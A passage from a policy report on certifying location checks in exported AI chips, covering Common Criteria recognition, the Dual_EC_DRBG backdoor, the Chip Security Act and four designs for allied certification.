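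NIAP was less demanding about profiles in January 2009, when its *Announcements* stated that the United States recognised other members' certificates up to EAL 4. It now requires exact conformance with a profile it has approved, as atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter #12* explains. Exact conformance rules out extra requirements as well as missing ones. A Dutch certificate that added AVA_VAN.5 testing of an AI chip's key storage might therefore fail to qualify, and the vendor might need a second certificate for the American list.

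The profile must also cover the product's core functionality, which NIAP defines as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". Nvidia markets GPUs for computing, not for reporting their location. A certificate for the security core alone might not satisfy this rule unless the vendor presented the core as a separate product.

Products for classified use must meet further conditions. According to a 2020 copy of the NSA's *Components List*, the agency could list a product while an American laboratory was still evaluating it, but a product evaluated by a foreign laboratory had to finish its evaluation and appear on NIAP's list first. The NSA also considered the supply chain and any foreign ownership, control or influence.

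National rules on cryptography can override even a jointly written profile. atsec's *What NIAP's Latest CAVP Mapping Means for CNSA Compliance* reports that NIAP's table of permitted algorithms takes precedence over collaborative profiles and enforces the NSA's approved set, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA). From 1 July 2027, NIAP will stop listing products that do not comply, according to atsec's *CNSA Compliance to Be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, and a newer version of the set becomes mandatory in 2028. A chip that signs location challenges with fixed circuits could not switch algorithms, so it might lose its place on the list even if its key was as safe as before.

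American officials object when other countries do something similar. Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* describes a US government trade report that criticises South Korea's National Intelligence Service for accepting the Korean algorithms ARIA and SEED, but not the international standard AES, in network equipment for public institutions. Each country has security reasons for its list, but each list also suits some vendors better than others.

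When NIAP has no profile for a type of product, a US government control reproduced in Cloudaware's *SA-4(7) Acquisition Process* requires any cryptographic module the product relies on to have FIPS 140 validation or NSA approval. No approved profile appears to exist for location checks on AI chips. An agency following this control could therefore accept a GPU with a FIPS certificate, even though FIPS testing doesn't cover location.

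#### A certificate that the NSA's own warning did not stop

National control of the list has not always made it more reliable. In January 2024 the software company Ivanti disclosed that attackers could use flaws in two of its products, Connect Secure and Policy Secure, to enter networks. On 29 January the NSA issued an emergency directive for national-security systems. NIAP still certified both products on 23 February.

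NIAP's procedures did not require staff to check for such directives, although staff had access to the portal that distributed them. The staff also did not know about a fifth flaw, which Ivanti had disclosed two weeks before the certification. Ivanti had chosen to have Connect Secure tested as a network device rather than as a virtual private network, its main function.

The DoD Office of Inspector General told NIAP about the problem in May 2024, but both products were still on the list in July 2025. By then, NIAP had also certified newer versions. It has since revised its rules so that it can withdraw a certificate from a product that US law or a directive bars from national-security systems.

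NIAP also puts the products it certifies on the international list, so other CCRA members could have relied on an American certificate for a product that the NSA had already warned American users about. The same could happen with an AI chip if one partner learned of a flaw through intelligence channels and protected only its own systems.

### Why a location check falls close to the exception

If the United States relied on an unreliable certificate for a location check, it could license exports that its law was meant to stop, whereas a ministry that buys a poor firewall puts its own network at risk. The Commerce Department could therefore issue a regulation requiring its own evaluation, and recognising a foreign certificate instead would then conflict with national law. The Bureau of Industry and Security already does something similar by accepting only US-headquartered laboratories for certain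 chips bound for China.

Secrecy could also prevent a state from explaining a good reason for rejecting a certificate. The NSA might know how a foreign state extracts keys from a certain type of chip but be unable to tell a Dutch certifier without revealing its source. If the NSA rejected the Dutch certificate on those grounds, it could not show the Dutch government that the reason was technical rather than commercial.

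An importing state could also use the exception. If Malaysian law barred equipment in sensitive data centres from reporting to servers abroad, Malaysia could refuse to recognise an American certificate for a chip that did so. Both governments would then be using the exception for the feature that the arrangement was meant to cover.

### Certifiers inside intelligence agencies

Five of the 13 countries in the original CCRA (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) joined through their signals-intelligence agencies, which intercept foreign communications. NIST also took part for the United States. Spain's participant in the 2010 SOG-IS agreement was the Centro Criptológico Nacional, part of its intelligence service.

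Governments have a practical reason to involve agencies that make and break codes in certification: these agencies employ many of the people who can judge whether a product's cryptography is sound. But when such an agency learns of a flaw, it may have to choose between telling the vendor and using the flaw to spy. Evaluating an AI chip would also give the agency a detailed description of how the chip protects its keys.

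Other countries separate certification from foreign intelligence. Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI are not part of their countries' foreign intelligence services, and Japan's certifier is a public agency that promotes information technology. There appears to be no public case of a certifier approving a product so that its parent agency could exploit a known flaw. The suspicion comes mainly from the history of one cryptographic standard.

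### Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, and FIPS 140 modules could use it as an approved generator.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse the calculation. The generator also keeps a secret number, s. In each round it takes two steps:

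1. It multiplies P by s and uses the horizontal coordinate of the result as the new s.
2. It multiplies Q by the new s, takes the horizontal coordinate of that result, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest.

The standard gave values for P and Q without showing how the NSA had chosen them. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, pointed out that whoever chose the points could know a secret number e for which P = e × Q. That person could take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, and recover the point s × Q. Multiplying it by e gives

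e × (s × Q) = s × (e × Q) = s × P

The horizontal coordinate of s × P is the generator's next secret number. The attacker could check the 65,536 guesses against further output to find the right one, and then predict every later number.

Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that the NSA had kept such a number. Outsiders could not find out whether it had, because calculating e from P and Q is infeasible. The generator's output would look normal either way.

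#### Validated modules

Some vendors adopted it despite the warning. RSA Security had made it the default generator in its BSAFE software library, and the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, included it as an option in a validated module. The standard allowed developers to create their own points, which would have removed the suspected backdoor, but according to OpenSSL's developers, FIPS validation required the points printed in the standard.

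In December 2013 the OpenSSL developers announced that a bug made their version of the generator unusable, although it had passed the official tests. The validation process had kept the suspicious points in place but missed the bug. Nobody had noticed, probably because the module's other generators worked.

#### Withdrawal

In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described an NSA programme to influence commercial encryption standards. The New York Times linked the programme to Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator. It dropped the generator from a draft revision of its guidance in April 2014 and left it out of the final version in 2015. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default in the company's BSAFE software.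 RSA Security denied knowingly weakening its products.

Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew e, though most cryptographers now believe it did. A later incident showed that the design was dangerous no matter who chose the points. In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that the firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own Q, which someone had replaced in 2012. Because of the design, changing that one constant could have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

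#### Effects on trust

NIST asked outside experts to review its process, and in 2014 they advised it to hire more cryptographers and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. Other governments' experts also became more suspicious of the NSA. When the agency proposed two encryption methods, Simon and Speck, as international standards, delegates from allied countries including Germany and Japan resisted. Reuters reported in 2017 that some feared the NSA could break the methods. The standards committee rejected both in 2018, although no one had published a practical attack on the full versions.

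The effect on FIPS validation is harder to see. Federal agencies still had to buy validated modules, vendors continued to submit them, and Canada remained a partner. This may reflect buyers' few alternatives more than their trust in the programme. Canada's role also offered little reassurance, since a leaked memo quoted by the New York Times said the NSA gained control of drafting the international version of the standard after informal dealings with Canada's signals-intelligence agency. A second reviewer gives foreign buyers less protection if it is a close intelligence partner of the first.

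### China's summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and to submit supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

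Nvidia issued a denial and published a longer statement a few days later. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the statement's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia also argued that user-controlled software features differ from hardware backdoors.

The regulator does not appear to have published technical evidence for its allegation. It had a reason to discourage purchases, since China wants its companies to use domestic chips. Nvidia had an equally obvious reason to deny it. An American certificate would probably not have helped, because the NSA runs the scheme that would have issued it.

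Nvidia's distinction has also become less reassuring. In 2025 it could present monitoring software as optional, but in November 2026 it announced that AI cloud providers outside the United States would be required to install it.

### Proving that the feature does nothing else

A certificate for a location check would need to show the exporting state that the check works and the importing state that it does nothing else. Both would have to be shown for the same parts of the chip.

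| Part | What the exporting state wants to know | What the importing state wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Location key | The owner cannot copy it | Nobody else holds a copy or can predict it |
| Messages | The owner cannot fake them | They carry only the listed information |
| Commands | The owner cannot switch off the check unnoticed | Outsiders cannot use the check to slow or stop the chip |
| Updates | The owner cannot install altered firmware | The vendor cannot quietly add functions later |

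A laboratory can show that a feature works by using it and trying to defeat it. These tests may miss an attack, but the laboratory knows what the feature should do. A hidden function, however, might respond only to a command that the laboratory never tries. Suppose a chip shuts down when it receives one secret 64-bit number. Trying every possibility at a billion per second would take about 580 years, and the designer could use a longer number. Evaluators have to study the design to rule out such a function.

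Reviewers from both states could connect the design to a working chip in four steps:

1. They read the source code of the location feature and of any other firmware that can use it.
2. Each state's reviewers compile the code separately. If the build is reproducible, they get exactly the same file.
3. They compare this file with the firmware that the vendor ships.
4. They use attestation to check that a chip is running that firmware.

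Without the second and third steps, the vendor could show reviewers harmless code and ship something else. Britain encountered this problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. At a centre in Banbury, Huawei employees examined the source code of equipment used in British networks, and a board led by British officials oversaw the centre. In 2018, after years of these reviews, the board reported that the centre could not confirm that the code it had examined was the code running on the equipment.

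Even a perfect firmware match does not verify the hardware. The chip's circuits can contain functions that do not appear in the firmware, and attestation relies on those circuits to report the firmware accurately. The reviewers would also need an unencrypted copy of any firmware that the vendor normally encrypts.

Joint inspection could reduce some of the distrust between two certifying states. Both governments could pick chips at random from ordinary deliveries, so that the vendor could not prepare special samples. Specialists could remove the layers of a few chips, photograph the circuits and compare them with the design. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so a full comparison may be impractical. The specialists could concentrate on the security core and its connections, but they might miss a hidden function elsewhere on the chip.

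The messages are easier to control. A location reply needs a signature but doesn't have to be secret, so the chip could send it unencrypted and let the owner record everything. A dishonest design could then hide data only in the random number k that ordinary ECDSA uses for each signature. Deterministic ECDSA, which needs no random k, would largely close this channel. Reviewers with a test chip whose key they knew could calculate each signature in advance and check that the chip produced it.

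The reviewers could work on the vendor's premises to limit the risk of leaks to smugglers, but they would need to bring their own tools. If they had to use the vendor's compiler on the vendor's computers, a matching file would be much weaker evidence.

### Whether mandated checks add vulnerabilities

Some critics argue that a location check makes chips less secure even if it has no hidden functions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes this case against the 2025 text of the Chip Security Act. American and allied governments use the same chips that the United States exports, so an attacker who broke the location mechanism could learn where sensitive systems are and perhaps use it to disrupt them. Older chips would keep any flaw for as long as they remained in service.

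The Center is also concerned about what might follow. The Senate version would require the Commerce and Defense departments to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips, which could mean slowing or disabling them. An attacker who gained control of such a mechanism might be able to do the same to a hospital's chips.

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the text forbids backdoors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. It does not stop a vendor from adding one or Congress from requiring one later. The supporters are right about what the bill requires now, but the critics have reason to worry about what the study might lead to.

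The group's technical argument is stronger. A software update could add timing-based location checks that use the attestation functions Nvidia's chips already have. The software would not need access to customers' data or the ability to stop the chip. Companies would hold the location records and notify the government only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Sites without network connections could use physical audits or certifications by an American-headquartered company that controls the chips.

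This would require new software rather than new hardware, but software can also have flaws. The chip would have to process messages from outside servers, and an error in the code that handles them could let an attacker in. The companies' location records would also be valuable to spies. Both risks seem manageable and are probably smaller than those of a remote shutdown function.

Both sides discuss the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data field that gave the government access, and so keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor, which is not what Blaze showed. His result is a better warning about dishonest owners defeating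 a mandated feature than about outsiders breaking in. The CAIS Action Fund points out that Clipper was meant to give access to private communications, whereas a location check does not need to read any.

Neither side cites a test of whether a location check makes a particular chip easier to attack. A laboratory could attack the same GPU with and without the check and report any attack that worked only with it. The ANSSI agreement is already a partial model for this. Under it, laboratories are asked to comment, where relevant, on weaknesses that a product introduces into its surroundings. For an AI chip, those surroundings would include the server, the data centre's network and the database of locations.

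## Four designs for an allied chip certificate

In December 2026 the US Congress was preparing to pass the Chip Security Act as part of its annual defence bill. Under the Act, the Secretary of Commerce would decide which location checks are good enough for exported AI chips, so an allied government's certificate would help an exporter only if the Secretary chose to rely on it. The published versions of the Act do not require independent testing or mention foreign certificates, but they allow both.

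### The Chip Security Act from 2025 to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. It would give the Secretary 180 days after enactment to require that advanced AI chips have location verification, by any feasible method, before export. Licence holders would also have to report credible information that a chip had moved, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga and seven co-sponsors introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

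A July redraft, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to one year and listed four kinds of acceptable mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it controls the chips and can account for all of them
- timed replies to a landmark server
- other mechanisms that the Secretary finds can verify location with significant confidence.

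The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an August draft to add the Act to that year's defence bill, kept the deadline and the list.

Only one of the three named mechanisms, timed replies, depends on functions that a chip laboratory could certify. If Commerce let exporters comply through audits alone, they would have little reason to pay for a chip certificate.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Huizenga said in the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), that the bill had benefited from technical assistance from the administration and feedback from industry.

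By then the requirement had changed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, under which the check is whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", not whether it is at its licensed address. In Huizenga's next version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), this term covers countries under a US arms embargo and any others the Secretary adds. Timing can check this more easily than it can check an address, because a fast reply can rule out China even when it cannot distinguish Singapore from Malaysia.

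Huizenga's June 2026 amendment also gave the Secretary more discretion. The committee's version required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the amendment requires them only as far as they are consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations. The committee's version required the final rule to include a duty to report chips that fail a check, but under the amendment the rule only "may include" one. The Secretary could also waive any requirement that would unduly burden US competitiveness, subject to several conditions and 30 days' notice to Congress.

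It is unclear whether the House adopted the June amendment. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A week earlier, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that Senate leaders would put the Act into their version. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate version included the Act by November, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

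Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package. Eastland cites unnamed people who said the bill had undergone "minimal changes". As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text, and there appears to be no later report of its release, passage or signature, so details of the June text may differ from the eventual law.

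#### Deadlines

If the June deadlines survive and the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026, the timetable would be as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress naming the planned mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and requirement for exported chips | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
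| First assessment of possible improvements | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Requirement to adopt those improvements, if the Secretary wants one | 2 years after the assessment | 31 December 2030 |

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory for four years. That is a fair reading of the limits, although the Secretary could move faster. Even the one-year limit would be short for a certifier, because a Common Criteria profile started in January 2027 would probably not be ready before early 2028, and an evaluation would follow.

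#### Who would judge the mechanisms

Under the U.S. House text of June 2026, the Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, but decides alone. The Secretary must also seek advice from industry, academics, federally funded research centres and experts in hardware security. None of these advisers has to test a chip, and the Secretary does not have to follow their advice.

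The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would run the programme. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten full-time staff and cost $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not mention laboratory work, so the Bureau would probably have to rely on someone else's tests or the vendor's word.

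The June text's provisions for later improvements are the closest it comes to requiring a security evaluation. The Secretary would have to assess how easy the methods under consideration are to tamper with, what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale, and whether they would add new vulnerabilities. A good laboratory report would cover these points, but the assessment is due a year after the first requirement takes effect.

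The June text comes closest to accepting foreign evidence in its second kind of mechanism, "periodic attestations". These are company statements that all the chips are accounted for, not the signed measurements that a GPU produces. The July 2025 draft accepted such statements only from US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. The June text also accepts them from any entity that the Secretary considers reliable, which could include a foreign auditor. But the same clause still requires a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary to control the chips, so it is unclear how much the addition achieves.

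Other provisions would give the Secretary reasons to work with allies. Mechanisms could differ by region, and the regulations would have to explain how they apply in countries with data-protection or data-localisation laws. The Secretary could also recommend looser export controls for countries that receive chips with approved mechanisms. This would give countries such as Malaysia a reason to help examine the chips.

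### What researchers have proposed

Researchers who study hardware-enabled governance, which uses functions built into chips to enforce rules on AI, have said more about what these functions must withstand than about who should certify them. O'Gara and colleagues want the functions to resist state-backed attackers. Even an AVA_VAN.5 certificate might not show that they can, because evaluators seldom spend more than three months attacking a product.

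CSIS's proposal for a review led by NIST, with industry and allies, would fit the Act well. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the Secretary would not need another department to run the review. A single review would soon be out of date, though, because firmware changes and attacks improve.

Avellar and Grunewald's concern about the lack of accreditation for export auditors applies mainly to on-site inspections. Rehman adds that "periodic" inspections are too predictable, because an owner who knows the date can move evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman would make inspections random and require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. The June text only permits such a record.

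No researcher appears to have published a complete scheme that names the certifier, the required resistance to attack and the procedure for withdrawing a certificate. The four designs below are therefore illustrative and apply the rules of existing schemes to AI chips. Their timetables and procedures for handling flaws are inferences from those schemes.

### The four designs

#### A collaborative profile under the CCRA

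Governments and vendors would write a collaborative protection profile for location checks and attestation. Any of the 18 issuing members could certify a chip against it, and all 36 members would be expected to recognise the certificate. The members would not need a new agreement, and the certifiers in Singapore and Malaysia could take part from the start.

The main weakness is the level of testing. A collaborative profile allows recognition above EAL 2, but Article 2 of the CCRA limits the profile's requirements to those of EAL 4. At that level, a laboratory tests against attackers with "enhanced-basic" attack potential (AVA_VAN.3). A well-funded smuggler could be much more capable than that. Members could amend the arrangement, but they lowered its general limit in 2014 and might not want to raise this one.

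The Secretary of Commerce would also have to write the certificate into US regulations, because recognition by the American scheme would not bind Commerce.

#### A small high-assurance group

A few states with capable certifiers would recognise one another's AVA_VAN.5 certificates, as SOG-IS members did for smart cards. They would maintain a shared list of attacks and define a technical domain for AI chips that covers the core holding the key and its connection to the processor. A sensible group might include the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Japan and South Korea.

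SOG-IS is closed to the United States, Japan and South Korea, so the EU would have to negotiate an agreement with them. The United States might resist the EUCC's conditions, such as peer assessment, for a feature that enforces US export controls.

Admission would be slow if the group copied SOG-IS's rule that a certifier must already have issued three recognised certificates. If six certifiers each needed three AI chip certificates and vendors submitted three new chips a year, issuing all 18 certificates would take six years. Testing the certifiers' laboratories on a GPU with a known weakness would be quicker.

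#### A joint validation authority

Several governments would run one certifier and sign each certificate together, as the United States and Canada do for FIPS 140. Accredited laboratories would test the chips, and reviewers from every partner could read the full report. The partners would need stricter requirements than those in FIPS 140, which do not measure how hard it is to extract a key.

This design gives a junior partner the most influence before a certificate exists, because the partner can refuse to sign until its own reviewers are satisfied. But those reviewers would have to see how the chip protects its key. US export controls also cover technical information about advanced chips, so the Commerce Department might have to authorise sharing those details.

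Two partners could probably agree on a standard fairly quickly, especially if they started from FIPS 140. Six partners would take longer, and any one of them could delay a certificate.

#### A US-approved list open to allied laboratories

Commerce would publish its requirements, approve laboratories in allied countries and keep a list of the chips that passed. A laboratory in Japan could test a chip and send its report to NIST, which would advise the Secretary on whether to list the chip. Sweden's certification body already helps vendors submit products for an American list in a similar way.

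Commerce could start this design without a treaty, and it fits how the Act allocates authority. But it would be unilateral acceptance by the United States rather than mutual recognition. Allies would do some of the testing without a vote on the requirements, and Commerce could drop a laboratory or chip at any time. Commerce would also have to be more open to foreign laboratories than it was for China-bound chips.

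An importing state would still need its own evidence about hidden functions. The laboratory could write a second report for that government on what the feature sends and which commands it accepts, if the vendor agreed before testing began.

#### Comparison

The dates below are rough estimates. They assume that work starts in January 2027 and that vendors cooperate.

| | CCRA profile | High-assurance group | Joint authority | US-approved list |
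|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assurance reached** | Up to AVA_VAN.3 | Up to AVA_VAN.5 | Whatever the partners require | Whatever Commerce requires |
| **First certificate or listing** | 2028 to 2031 | 2030 or later | About 2029 with two partners, later with more | 2028 |
| **Membership** | 36 states, 18 of them able to certify | About six | Two to six | One government, with laboratories in several states |
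| **Who sees the chip's design** | The laboratory and one certifier | The same, plus some visiting assessors | The laboratory and reviewers from every partner | The laboratory and US reviewers |
| **Who can refuse** | Any member, if its law conflicts or the use is classified | The same, unless members narrow the exceptions | Any partner, before signing | Commerce |
| **Who can withdraw** | The certifier that issued the certificate | The certifier that issued the certificate | The partners, under their voting rule | Commerce |

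Only the US-approved list seems likely to produce results near the Act's first deadline, but the high-assurance group is the only design that starts from an established way to measure how well a chip resists attack by a capable owner. To combine the two, Commerce could require AVA_VAN.5 testing for its list, approve a few allied laboratories that can do it, and let their governments build a recognition agreement on the results. The allies would have to trust Commerce to share power later, so they might want a written commitment to do so by a set date.

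### A certified chip with an extractable key

Suppose that the Netherlands certifies an American company's GPU and that the United States, Japan and Singapore accept the certificate. Over the next year the company exports 50,000 of these GPUs. A university team then finds a way to extract the location key.

The attack scored 27 points in the earlier example, where copying the key from each additional GPU takes less than a week. The GPU still works afterwards, so a smuggler can sell it.

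The team tells the vendor first, as security researchers usually do. What happens next depends on the design.

**Under the CCRA profile**, the vendor reports the attack to the Dutch certifier, which may have no reason to withdraw the certificate. If the profile uses the smart-card scale, the attack scores well above the 21 points that AVA_VAN.3 requires, so the certificate would still be correct even though a well-equipped smuggler could defeat the location check. The other three governments might learn of the attack only when the team published it. If the Dutch certifier did withdraw the certificate, the international list might not give a reason.

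**Under the high-assurance group**, the chip had an AVA_VAN.5 certificate, which requires at least 31 points. The Dutch certifier has to suspend the certificate or lower it to AVA_VAN.4. It also sends details of the attack to the other certifiers, whose laboratories check whether other chips use the same core. Singapore accepts the group's certificates but is not a member, so it is not told about the attack unless the agreement requires members to warn non-members.

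If Singapore found out eleven weeks late, roughly as Estonia did with ROCA, a workshop with 20 workstations could prepare another 220 GPUs for smuggling in that time, assuming each workstation copied one key a week.

**Under the joint authority**, all four governments have signed the certificate as partners. They learn of the attack together when the vendor or laboratory reports it, and they can compare the attack with the original test report. If suspension needs everyone's agreement, the United States could delay it to protect an American company, or Singapore could delay it to protect its data centres. A safer rule would require unanimity to issue a certificate but let any partner suspend one for a limited period, such as 30 days, while the others examine the evidence.

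**Under the US-approved list**, the Dutch laboratory tested the chip, and Japan and Singapore chose to follow the list. Commerce can remove the chip the day it learns of the attack. It could also keep the chip listed while it investigates, or stay silent because it heard of the attack through intelligence channels. The Dutch laboratory might be asked to reproduce the attack, but a confidentiality agreement could stop it from telling the Dutch government. Commerce should therefore promise to warn every government that relies on the list, and the laboratories' contracts should let them warn those governments too.

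#### Installed chips

Withdrawing the certificate does not stop the 50,000 GPUs already abroad from working. The landmarks keep receiving valid signatures, some of which might now come from copied keys. A firmware update might block further extractions, but copied keys would still work. If the key was fused into the GPU at the factory, the vendor cannot replace it remotely.

Investigators could use the landmark records to narrow the search, starting with GPUs that had stopped communicating for several days or had taken unusually long to come online after export. Identifying those delays would require a record of when each GPU left and where it was supposed to go, a record that the U.S. House text of June 2026 leaves optional.

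Governments would then need to see actual GPUs. Suppose that smugglers have diverted 1,000 of the 50,000, or 2%, and that officials call in 150 at random. If staff can recognise replicas, the chance that the sample includes at least one diverted GPU is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

The owner could not produce that GPU, and officials would know where to look next. But this small sample would not show how many GPUs were missing. If a smuggler had moved only 50, the sample would have about a 14% chance of including at least one of them.

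Calling in GPUs without notice also avoids the problem Rehman raises with periodic audits. It would probably require cooperation from officials in Singapore, who would be more willing to help if someone had told them about the flaw promptly.

#### Export licences

Withdrawing a certificate would not automatically cancel an export licence under any of the four designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security can suspend or revoke licences under its existing rules, so it could stop GPUs that had not yet shipped. Japan and Singapore could stop accepting the certificate for their own purchases, but they could not revoke an American licence.

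The June text of the Act seems to apply the requirement when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A data centre could therefore probably keep its installed GPUs but might be unable to resell them until they had an acceptable mechanism. The rule might also require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. On a strict reading, reports could be due on all 50,000 GPUs at once, a heavy load for an office with about ten extra staff. The text allows reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism but does not define "reasonable".

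Under the Act's other mechanisms, Commerce could let exports continue while the vendor repaired the location check or redesigned the chip, if buyers accepted unannounced audits. It would be better to write this into each licence from the start, including who pays for the audits and how long they can substitute for a certified check. Otherwise Commerce would have to negotiate with every buyer after the attack became known, when smugglers could already be using it.
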